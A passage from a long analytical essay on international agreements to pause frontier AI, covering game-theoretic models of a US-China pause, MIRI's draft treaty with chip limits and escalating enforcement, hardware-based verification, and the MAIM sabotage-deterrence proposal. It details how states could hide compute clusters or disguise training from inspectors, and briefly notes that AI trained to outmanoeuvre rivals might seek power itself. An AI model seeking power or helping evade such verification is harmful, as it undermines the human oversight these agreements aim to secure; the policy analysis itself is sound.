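12 log₂(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

After one year this is 7 months, and after two years it is less than 4. The agreement lasts until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement can't start. If only completing the 18-month transition is decisive, the agreement lasts until month 22.8.

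The United States could also cheat. Gan's baseline gives China a fixed 12 months to respond to a secret American programme, although such a programme would also benefit from growing compute. If he applies the same formula to the American programme, the agreement would again end at month 12.4. American cheating would also be harder to deter than Chinese cheating from the first months on.

The length of the agreement also depends on which country would do better in a race. If the United States expects 55 percent of the control instead of half, China gains less from cooperating and the agreement ends at month 10.8. At 60 percent, it ends at month 2.9. At 45 percent, China gains more and the agreement lasts until month 25.7. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A predicts that China will welcome an enforced tie because it is behind. A guaranteed tie would make China less tempted to cheat, but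 the United States would then gain less from the agreement and would pay for less monitoring.

### How much the assumptions matter

Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values he gives to survival and control, and the results are sensitive to them. If control is worth 8 instead of 4 and nothing else changes, cooperation is worth 4.3, an unanswered breakout 6.4 and a race 2.2. The necessary window rises to 8.9 months, and the agreement ends around month 11. If control is worth only 2, complying and cheating are both worth 1.6, so neither country has a reason to cheat on a rival that complies. Month 18.9 is therefore a worked example, not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

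The risks in the game are also milder than those in Gan's own simulations, where racing from the start of the pause carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart in response to a breakout, so monitoring can't deter one. After 6.1 months of safety research, the risk of a race has fallen enough to make the threat to restart credible, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. It would need some other penalty or a good deal of trust to last through the first six months.

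When Gan reduces the leader's own risk from 75 to 25 percent, a race between the two countries has a 28 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The threat to restart is then credible from the beginning, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that, at the baseline cost of monitoring, they would pay for enough of it only in the first few days. Halving the cost extends this to 5.3 months. An agreement enforced only by the threat to race therefore requires governments to fear catastrophe enough to pay for inspections, but not so much that they wouldn't resume the race.

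The cost of monitoring in Gan's game covers only money and effort. It leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If a government thought this risk raised the cost of monitoring by three quarters, the agreement couldn't start in the baseline case.

Even an agreement that meets every condition might fail. Enough monitoring turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country does best by complying if its rival complies and by racing if its rival races. Two governments could therefore pay for all the monitoring and still race because each expected the other to. Gan's proof shows only that cooperation is possible.

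He counts a breakout as successful when the follower passes the frozen leader, which may make cheating look more attractive than it is. In his baseline, the leader still finishes the transition first even if it waits out the full 36 months. If finishing first is what brings control, a Chinese breakout would be worth less than 3.2, and much less monitoring would deter it. The 3.2 payoff makes sense if China could use a temporary lead to do lasting damage, for example through a cyberattack.

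Two simplifications bias the model in opposite directions. Every finding in the game is true and public, but in reality a false alarm could restart the race even if both countries had complied. The game is also played only once, whereas a real agreement that both sides renewed every few months would give each a continuing benefit that it could lose by defecting.

### Five years of growing compute

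Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, compared with 36 in Gan's game, and begins when AI reaches the level of top human experts rather than when it automates machine learning engineering. Gan calls his condition a test that Plan A must pass, but he doesn't solve the game for Plan A's pause.

In a rough extension of his baseline to five years, a secret Chinese programme would catch up in a little over a month near the end, and the two countries would buy enough monitoring only if it cost about a sixth of what it does in the baseline. Under Plan A's shared ceiling, the two countries should enter the pause roughly level, so the formula for equals probably fits better. With that formula, a decisive lead that takes 12 months to build at the start of the pause takes about 16 days at the end.

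Inspectors might manage even that at the licensed data centres. Equipment that watches the chips continuously could reveal a forbidden training run within days, and each extra finding might cost very little once it was running. But this depends on hardware that does not exist yet, and the plan estimates that preparing it would take one to two years.

Gan's model assumes that a cheating country uses its whole national programme, but under Plan A a cheat would have only a small fraction of that, in hidden chips. By Gan's formulas, a secret programme with 1.5 percent of China's compute and no way to add to it would need between two and a half and three years to catch up with a leader six months ahead. That time would shorten during the pause only if the programme gained compute, so inspecting chip factories may do more to preserve the agreement than inspecting data centres. Smuggling on the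 scale that Epoch describes would provide such a gain. Open research would also help a hidden programme, which could copy the latest methods without stealing them.

The declared chips become more dangerous too. If compute doubles every six months for five years, the two countries will end the pause with about a thousand times as much as they started with. Gan keeps the value of a race at 1.0 however late the agreement fails, but a race with that much compute could be far faster and harder to control. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that this matters little to someone who already thinks an uncontrolled race is 99 percent likely to end in extinction. For someone who puts the risk at 10 percent because a shortage of compute would slow AI down, the accumulated chips could make the outcome much worse than if nobody had paused.

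Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted messages from China to keep working. If China detected cheating, it could stop American AI development without an attack, which is a harsher response than restarting its own AI development. If this reduced the payoff from cheating that is caught in time from 1.0 to 0, a 22 percent chance of detection would deter cheating, and the agreement in Gan's baseline would last until about month 31 instead of month 18.9. But if the United States could shut down Chinese chips in return, acting would put China's own data centres at risk, and China might hesitate when the evidence was unclear.

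A shorter pause would fit within the time limit but defeat its purpose. Lifland does not think that researchers are just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. Freezing the number of chips would also keep time from running out, but Plan A relies on compute for its promised prosperity. In the scenario, governments pay each citizen a dividend pegged to compute, which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If compute grew as fast as the dividend, it would double every four months just before the five-year pause began, which is faster than in Gan's baseline.

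## A proposed treaty to halt superintelligence: chip limits and escalating enforcement

Plan A would let AI reach the level of the best human experts before its long pause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants governments to halt AI development well before that. Its governance team published a full draft treaty in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty proposes a worldwide halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades.

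The draft starts from the argument that superintelligence built with today's methods would cause human extinction, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Gan's model requires governments to threaten to restart the race if a country cheats, but governments that believed this argument could not make that threat credibly. The draft therefore gives no country a right to resume development. Instead, the other members would try to stop the country that cheated, first with sanctions and ultimately by force.

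### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and the ceiling that applies | Only with approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Less than 10²² operations | Free |

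Training the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model took about three times as many operations as the main ceiling would allow, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better algorithms get more out of the same compute. People could keep using existing models, and a technical body could permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

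Governments would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. A cluster of that size would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters could keep using their chips remotely after the move. Each government would update its register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction.

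Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The treaty's governing council could cap production, which would help keep the response window from shrinking as it does in Gan's model.

The research rules cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so they think officials could track a large share of the people who matter.

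An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty by consensus. The technical body's director could tighten the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

### How a hidden cluster would come to notice

If a member government kept 10,000 H100s in an undeclared building, the chips could complete a forbidden training run in 28 hours and perform about 300 times as many operations in a year.

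Sales records might expose the cluster first, as they would under Plan A. A technician who helped build the site might report it, since the draft promises asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A satellite might also spot the cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how satellite detection fails as sites get smaller. What follows combines its findings with the training times in the draft.

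| Hidden H100s | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | A large site with a heavy power supply |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Cooling towers, which are unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Nothing distinctive |

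One automated search of satellite images found every data centre in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power demand of 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. The draft treaty's limit is 16 chips, about 1/600 of that number. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. Their timetable allows two years to register the smallest clusters, although the treaty text requires registration within 120 days.

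These figures also assume that nobody tries to hide the building. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a government could hide sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think sites at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. A cheat could divide its chips among many small buildings and train one model across all of them, but it would still have to obtain the chips. But the research group Epoch AI has traced only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

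A banned training run at a declared site would be easier to catch. The operator would have to hand over its code and data before any run above 10²² operations, and American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse permission. A dishonest operator might disguise training as ordinary service to customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep a log of what every chip did. Inspectors would rerun a sample of the work on computers that both sides trust, and check that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Inspectors could also limit the speed of connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Slow connections can carry a model's answers to customers but not the much larger flow of data needed for training.

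### Who decides, and what follows

The draft sets out a series of steps for the government that suspects the hidden cluster:

1. It notifies the accused government, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation fails to satisfy it, it asks the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. Once the Council agrees, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, and meanwhile foreign officials may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it.
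3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".
4. Governments then try trade and financial sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, they may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy the facility in a military strike.

The first two steps could take about six days, not counting the Council's deliberations, and the cluster could complete several forbidden runs in that time. This would not necessarily be disastrous, because Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the level they consider dangerous. But inspectors have to find the cluster before it far exceeds the ceiling.

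The greater weakness is in the second and third steps, because the Council acts only by consensus. If the hidden cluster were in China or the United States, the accused government could veto both the inspection and the finding. The Soviet Union had the same protection under the Biological Weapons Convention. The Iran deal avoided this problem with its snapback provision, under which no country could veto the return of UN sanctions.

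The draft treaty lets any member take Protective Actions without the Council's approval if it has "credible evidence" of a violation. In an emergency, the member may act without trying sanctions first. The member must publish its reasons, name its targets and stop when the threat is over, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States or China could presumably veto criticism of itself.

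In a dispute between the two leading powers, each would therefore have to judge the evidence itself. A veto would look suspicious, which may discourage an innocent government from using one. But a government might veto an inspection for reasons other than hiding a violation, as the case of Saddam Hussein showed. It might, for example, want to protect military secrets in the building.

The threat of force provides the penalty that Iklé found missing from arms control, because force would do much more than restore the earlier balance. In a post on covert projects, MIRI calls the resulting attitude "verification at gunpoint" and expects leaders who fear extinction to accept the risk of military retaliation. Such a threat is more credible against a weak country than against a nuclear power.

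Gathering chips in known places also makes inspections more dangerous for the country that admits them. Scher and colleagues count it as an advantage that these chips are easier to disable. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, this gives governments a reason to refuse inspections, because rivals could use the register that proves their compliance as a list of targets.

A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to send its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or make them unusable. Even after leaving, it would face Protective Actions if it worked towards superintelligence.

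### Countries that never join

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. A treaty between the two leaders would therefore gain limited time unless they could also restrain other countries.

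The plan relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and three companies dominate the market for the memory those processors need. Members would refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders. An outsider's existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Renting chips over the internet would not help it much, because the rented chips would be in members' data centres, where inspectors could see a forbidden run. The coalition could also ban such rentals.

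A country considering a race would then expect to spend years building a chip industry in plain view, with sabotage likely before it finished. Joining would give it access to the coalition's computers. Poorer members would also get technical help, and richer ones would pay for part of the monitoring. MIRI argues in a post on non-members that these benefits, together with import bans on outsiders' AI services, would make staying out worse than joining.

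This is most convincing for countries that have few chips when the treaty begins, and least convincing if China stays out, because China has many chips and a growing chip industry. Chipmaking equipment is a particular worry even among members, because a country might join, buy machines for its own factories and then leave. The draft therefore requires the Council to approve every transfer of chipmaking machines.

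MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea as an example of how the world deals with a country that defies it. Scher and colleagues concede that North Korea built a nuclear bomb anyway, and they hold that a single superintelligence anywhere would be a catastrophe. By that standard, the coalition would have to do much better than governments have done with nuclear weapons. It does have one advantage, because making modern AI chips requires far more complex machines than enriching uranium does.

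### Rules on the chip, or reports from it

The draft relies on inspectors and cameras at first because nobody can yet trust a chip to report on its own use. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie imagine a secure processor attached to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant casing, and compare two kinds of agreement that governments could base on it.

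Under the first approach, the chips enforce the rules. A chip will not start a forbidden training run, and its owner can change the rules only with digital signatures from all or most of the member governments. Under the second approach, the processor certifies what the chip has done, but nothing stops the owner from breaking the rules. The other governments respond when they see a breach or when the reports stop.

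Chips that block forbidden work can keep a country that obeys the treaty from responding quickly when another defects. Suppose one country secretly finds a flaw that unlocks its chips, and its rival discovers this a month later. The rival's own chips are still locked. To catch up, it must find a flaw of its own, build new chips or get the members to sign new rules, which the defector may be able to block by withholding its signature. If the chips only reported violations, the rival could start the same day, and the defector's head start would be little more than the time the rival took to notice.

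Aarne and Petrie use a simple condition to show why this matters. Let the agreement be worth 1 to each country and let winning a race be worth U. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If D is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the chance that the first defector wins a race that does not, defecting is a bad bet when

U(1 − D)q < 1.

If complying is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as q, the defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, is below 74 percent. If quick responses keep q at 60 percent, defecting is worth 0.81, less than complying. If locked chips delay the response and raise q to 80 percent, defecting is worth 1.08 and the agreement fails. The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If that rises to 2, q must stay below 56 percent, which leaves almost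 no room for a head start. The model treats defeat by a human rival and destruction by AI as equally bad, but countries would probably prefer defeat, so the model somewhat understates the temptation to defect.

Reporting has the serious drawback of leaving every country with a large stock of unlocked chips, which it could switch to forbidden work at once if the agreement collapsed. Locked chips would be safer if a few hours of such work could bring a decisive advantage, because a response would come too late. In 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find it plausible that a few hours would be enough.

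MIRI's draft treaty is mostly a reporting system, though it would also allow switches that let the Executive Council disable a member's chips remotely. Being able to restart quickly is less of an advantage under this treaty, because a country that resumed training in response to a breach would also be breaking the treaty. The country's unlocked chips might still deter a rival that doubted the country would obey the treaty in such a crisis.

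*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into chips as largely theoretical and rates limits that chips impose on their own links to other chips as speculative. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring hardware to take two to five years to develop, and then more time to install.

### Secret projects and shrinking thresholds

MIRI accepts that some chips would escape monitoring. In the post on covert projects, a member of the governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would remain unmonitored, and expects the number to fall as chips wear out. Two other treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their ceilings at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. A hidden project with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to exceed even that ceiling, while one with 500,000 could do so in about 23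 days if it could use them all together.

Secret research may be harder to stop than secret training. MIRI cites early evidence that researchers developed about two-thirds of recent algorithmic advances with less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so chip limits would have blocked only about a third. To address this, the draft treaty includes a list of approved techniques. If an inspector found an unlisted method in a run above 10²² operations on monitored chips, that would be evidence of banned research, so a secret team would need hidden chips to test its ideas at scale.

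Better algorithms would also weaken the thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run of 10²² operations, which needs no approval, could in a little over four years produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute by itself.

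This is why the draft restricts research, which its authors say they would rather not do. The MIRI post guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current pace. The four years would then become nearly 13, still shorter than the decades the halt might last. The technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would fail before the other parts of the system.

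The reply about researchers also assumes that humans do the research. The MIRI post said that AI was not yet good enough to drive progress, as far as its author knew, and warned that verification would become harder if that changed. That has since begun to change, with Claude writing most of Anthropic's new code. The draft would let existing models keep running, so a government could use them for banned research without training anything new. Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI could do much of the work of developing AI, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive measures. A treaty signed now would probably need such controls from the start.

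### Who decides when the halt ends

Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?*, a post on an economics blog, reproduces five questions that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, put in 2026 to advocates of a pause. He asked what conditions would have to be met before the halt could end, who would decide, and what would happen if the two countries disagreed on whether they had been met. He also asked whether governments would need to stop investors from funding AI projects abroad and take away researchers' passports, how advocates could accept measures typical of autocracies, and whether this meant that the agreement had to be global.

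MIRI's draft treaty aims for worldwide membership and forbids members to fund or supply banned research anywhere. This ban is narrower than general capital controls, but officials would still have to check what foreign AI investments were paying for. Export controls would help, because few chips would be available to buy in countries outside the treaty.

MIRI would discourage researchers with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile countries, though it does not propose taking away their passports, and would arrest those who did banned work abroad. It would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, as Western governments paid Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. These measures would considerably restrict some people's freedom. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse their system, but they think a race is worse because it might leave one to ten people in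 control of superintelligence. That argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty.

The proposal is least complete on how the halt would end. It lists several possible conditions, including years of success in safety research, expert agreement that the field's methods work, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. But the treaty has no end date, and changing it requires American and Chinese consent. If the two countries disagreed about whether AI had become safe enough, the halt would continue.

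In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specified the conditions under which it would have served its purpose and could end. He then graded possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute.

| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves national freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
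| A fixed end date | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |

The parties care most about progress in safety, but they may not agree on how to measure it. A council of experts could judge it, though a government might not want to be bound by their verdict. A record without incidents is easier to check, but someone who wanted the limits to stay could cause an incident on purpose, and safe use of today's models is weak evidence that stronger ones will be safe.

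Finke recommends that governments set the limits first and work out the conditions later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to build. Finke chose this notice period in case a country outside the agreement suddenly began to catch up.

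Under MIRI's draft, either leading power can prolong the halt by refusing to change it, whereas under Finke's plan a country that wants to resume can let it lapse by refusing both the conditions and the extension. Finke's version would be easier to join, especially for a government that doubts the danger, but it would deter cheating less well towards the end. A country that expected the limits to lapse in a few months would have little future cooperation to lose, and Finke warns that developers would use the remaining time to prepare for the restart.

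## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

MIRI's draft treaty allows sabotage and military strikes only as a last resort. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose relying on the threat of sabotage without waiting for a treaty. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would have little reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

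A state with sole control of a superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might find a way to disable their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI, its rivals would also be in danger. They therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect its makers to keep control.

The response would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and eventually hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. To make escalation more predictable, governments would discuss which projects they consider intolerable, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid fortifying them. Inspections could later replace some of the spying.

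Hendrycks and colleagues hold that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt made the weaker claim that it would "become the default regime" as governments recognised the danger. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. In *Refining MAIM* (April 2025), MIRI asked why governments were not yet threatening each other's AI projects, apart from restricting chip exports. A government's ability to attack a rival's project deters the rival only if the rival believes that some particular step would provoke an attack.

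### Preventing instead of retaliating

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is looser than the name suggests.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes a response | A nuclear attack | An AI project that might bring dominance |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker | Disrupts the project, at least at first |
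| What has to survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The ability to reach the rival's project |

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the nuclear case. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the fixed cost of acting. A first strike pays only if the prize is greater than

[I + (1 − π)D]/π.

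If D is 100 and I is 1, a strike with a 90 percent chance of success is worthwhile once the prize exceeds about 12, but with a 10 percent chance the prize has to exceed 910. Missiles that can survive an attack therefore deter a strike by making π, its chance of success, small. The same paper argues that an AI race has no equivalent to these missiles, because the winner would dominate the loser in every domain and the loser could no longer retaliate.

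Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference but reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons. Mazarr objected in an early 2026 RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, that this inverts what kept the Cold War stable. Neither superpower could hope to get away with a first strike, whereas under MAIM both sides would plan to strike first. A nuclear power can also wait to respond until missiles are in the air, but a government relying on MAIM has to act on a forecast.

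### Seeing the advance in time

Such a forecast would be hard to make. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies could count a rival's chips and data centres and still miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American counterparts, and senior American officials said it surprised them. Intelligence agencies would also have to watch many laboratories at once, and their spying might look like an attempt to steal the technology.

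Intelligence agencies watching for a rival's secret dash for superintelligence would miss some real dashes and raise some false alarms. Suppose the rival has a 5 percent chance of starting a dash in a given year. If the agencies notice 90 percent of real dashes but also raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one, only 32 percent of their alarms are true. A government that considered domination ten times as bad as a needless strike would attack anyway, because a 9 percent chance of a real dash would be enough for it to act. A government that feared domination even more would act on weaker evidence.

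Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a self-improving AI project would take months or years to reach superintelligence, leaving rivals time to disrupt it. They add that weak security at most laboratories makes spying easy, and that poor information about rivals would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. These arguments were reasonable in 2025, but the point about spying would no longer hold if laboratories improved their security.

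### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. A developer could also approach the line so gradually that no single step would justify an attack, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. At Anthropic, for example, Claude already writes most of the new code while people still direct the research. A foreign government would struggle to say at what percentage of automation, or on what date, the research became autonomous.

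Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and they note that nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. Governments could clarify their limits through continuing talks, and a small act of sabotage would itself show a rival that it had gone too far.

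But vague limits work better when the act itself is obvious. When a cyberattack blacks out a country, everyone knows it, even if nobody agreed beforehand on how large a blackout would justify war. If a laboratory's AI systems took over another tenth of its research, nobody outside would notice.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Governments can observe both more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. But the threat would then apply to much ordinary AI development, so a state that gave in to it would be accepting something close to a pause.

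### Whether a delay would deter

Sabotage may only slow a project down, because its developers can restart from the last undamaged version of a model, rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. In war games that a MIRI essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides continued more slowly. Cyberattacks and even missiles had not yet stopped AI development in any of the few games its author had seen. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

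Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, raise the more basic objection that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged. In the earlier example, compliance was worth 6 and unanswered cheating 10. If sabotage only puts the cheating state back where it would have been had it complied, being caught is also worth 6. Cheating is then never worse than complying, so even a 99 percent chance of sabotage would not deter it. If a sabotaged state also loses money worth 1, an 80 percent chance of sabotage is enough to deter cheating, but if success is worth 100 instead of 10, the chance has to be about 99 percent.

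To deter a determined state, the threat therefore has to include punishment beyond the loss of the project. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which adds a penalty even if the act succeeds. The upper steps of escalation in MAIM are punishment, and they are also the most likely to start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without deterring everyone. A state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would leave less for research. If rivals tied their threats to the riskiest methods, the racing state might choose safer ones. A commenter defending the scheme under Wildeford and Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* adds that the danger to a country comes from the gap between it and its rival, so a six-month setback could be enough to cancel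 a six-month lead. But the setback helps only if the follower keeps advancing in the meantime, so it would preserve a balance of power without giving anyone more time for safety research.

### Striking a nuclear-armed state

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers mutual sabotage a possible default. It cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on those of Iran and North Korea. None of these three countries could have retaliated with a large nuclear arsenal, as China and the United States could.

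Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the policy's ambiguity as proof that vague threats work, but the same ambiguity would also protect American data centres from China. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, especially if they were unsure that an AI lead would bring dominance. Governments now regard AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as outrageous.

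Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change, as norms about nuclear weapons did. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotaging it as self-defence. The target is unlikely to agree, particularly if it believes its project is for medicine or its own defence.

*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, gives rough probabilities for the main steps, assuming that the United States leads and China does the sabotage.

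| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | 60% |

He multiplies these and concludes that MAIM has about a 25 percent chance of slowing AI by six months or more. But by his own definitions, the first two steps are enough to produce that delay, and the chance of both is 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that both happen and the United States also backs down. The estimate also leaves out the case MAIM's supporters most hope for, in which the United States holds back because it expects sabotage and China never has to attack.

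Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because Russia can't hope to compete in AI. A pause between the United States and China might therefore also reduce the danger of a Russian attack, if Russia could see that neither country was about to win.

### Racing, deterrence or cooperation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare deterrence with the alternatives and rank international cooperation first. They argue that even the likely winner of an AI race should not race. They are undecided about deterrence, which might be better than a race but might also lead to nuclear war.

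Part of their case against racing is that it undermines safety research. Much of that research consists of testing models for dangerous behaviour, and a test has little value if competition keeps the developer from stopping when a model fails. Researchers also have less time to learn from each generation of models. If racing doubles the pace of development, a stronger generation replaces the current one in half the time.

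Racing may not bring dominance either, because a state might need to be many generations ahead, and a rival that fell behind could steal the leader's models or attack its data centres. The threat of sabotage therefore weakens the case for racing even if nobody adopts MAIM as a policy.

Deterrence could buy time for safety research and diplomacy, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect it to weaken. Sabotage works best against a few very large data centres, and better chips and algorithms will let developers do the same work in smaller, more scattered ones. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, the rate cited in MIRI's treaty proposal, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four, few enough that satellite surveillance could miss them.

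If AI systems learn to find and repair weaknesses in a project's software, covert sabotage and cyberattacks could stop working before missiles do. A state that wanted to keep up its threat would then have to rely on missile strikes, the option most likely to cause a war. Governments might also train AI systems to outmanoeuvre a hostile power, which could make the systems more likely to seek power themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure how much deterrence would add to this risk, since governments would probably train AI to serve national interests anyway.

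Cooperation changes the payoffs more favourably. In all three earlier versions of the table, racing was at least as good as holding back. The final version raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can share safety research and are less likely to fight.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against taking the numbers literally, but if we do, A should hold back as long as it thinks B has less than a two-in-three chance of racing. Enforcement raises that threshold. If sanctions would reduce a lone racer's payoff from 3 to 1, the threshold rises to 80 percent.

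Sanctions don't help a country that has held back while its rival wins, so its payoff is still 0. Sabotage can also protect that country by stopping the rival from winning. If a reliable threat of sabotage raised its payoff from 0 to 2, holding back would be better than racing, whatever B did. A threat could therefore reduce the fear that drives a race even if it didn't fully remove the temptation. This benefit disappears if carrying out the threat would probably start a war.

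Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement against a bid for dominance would have to be very strong and might have to punish even small violations. They found few concrete proposals and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

### Threats alongside a pause

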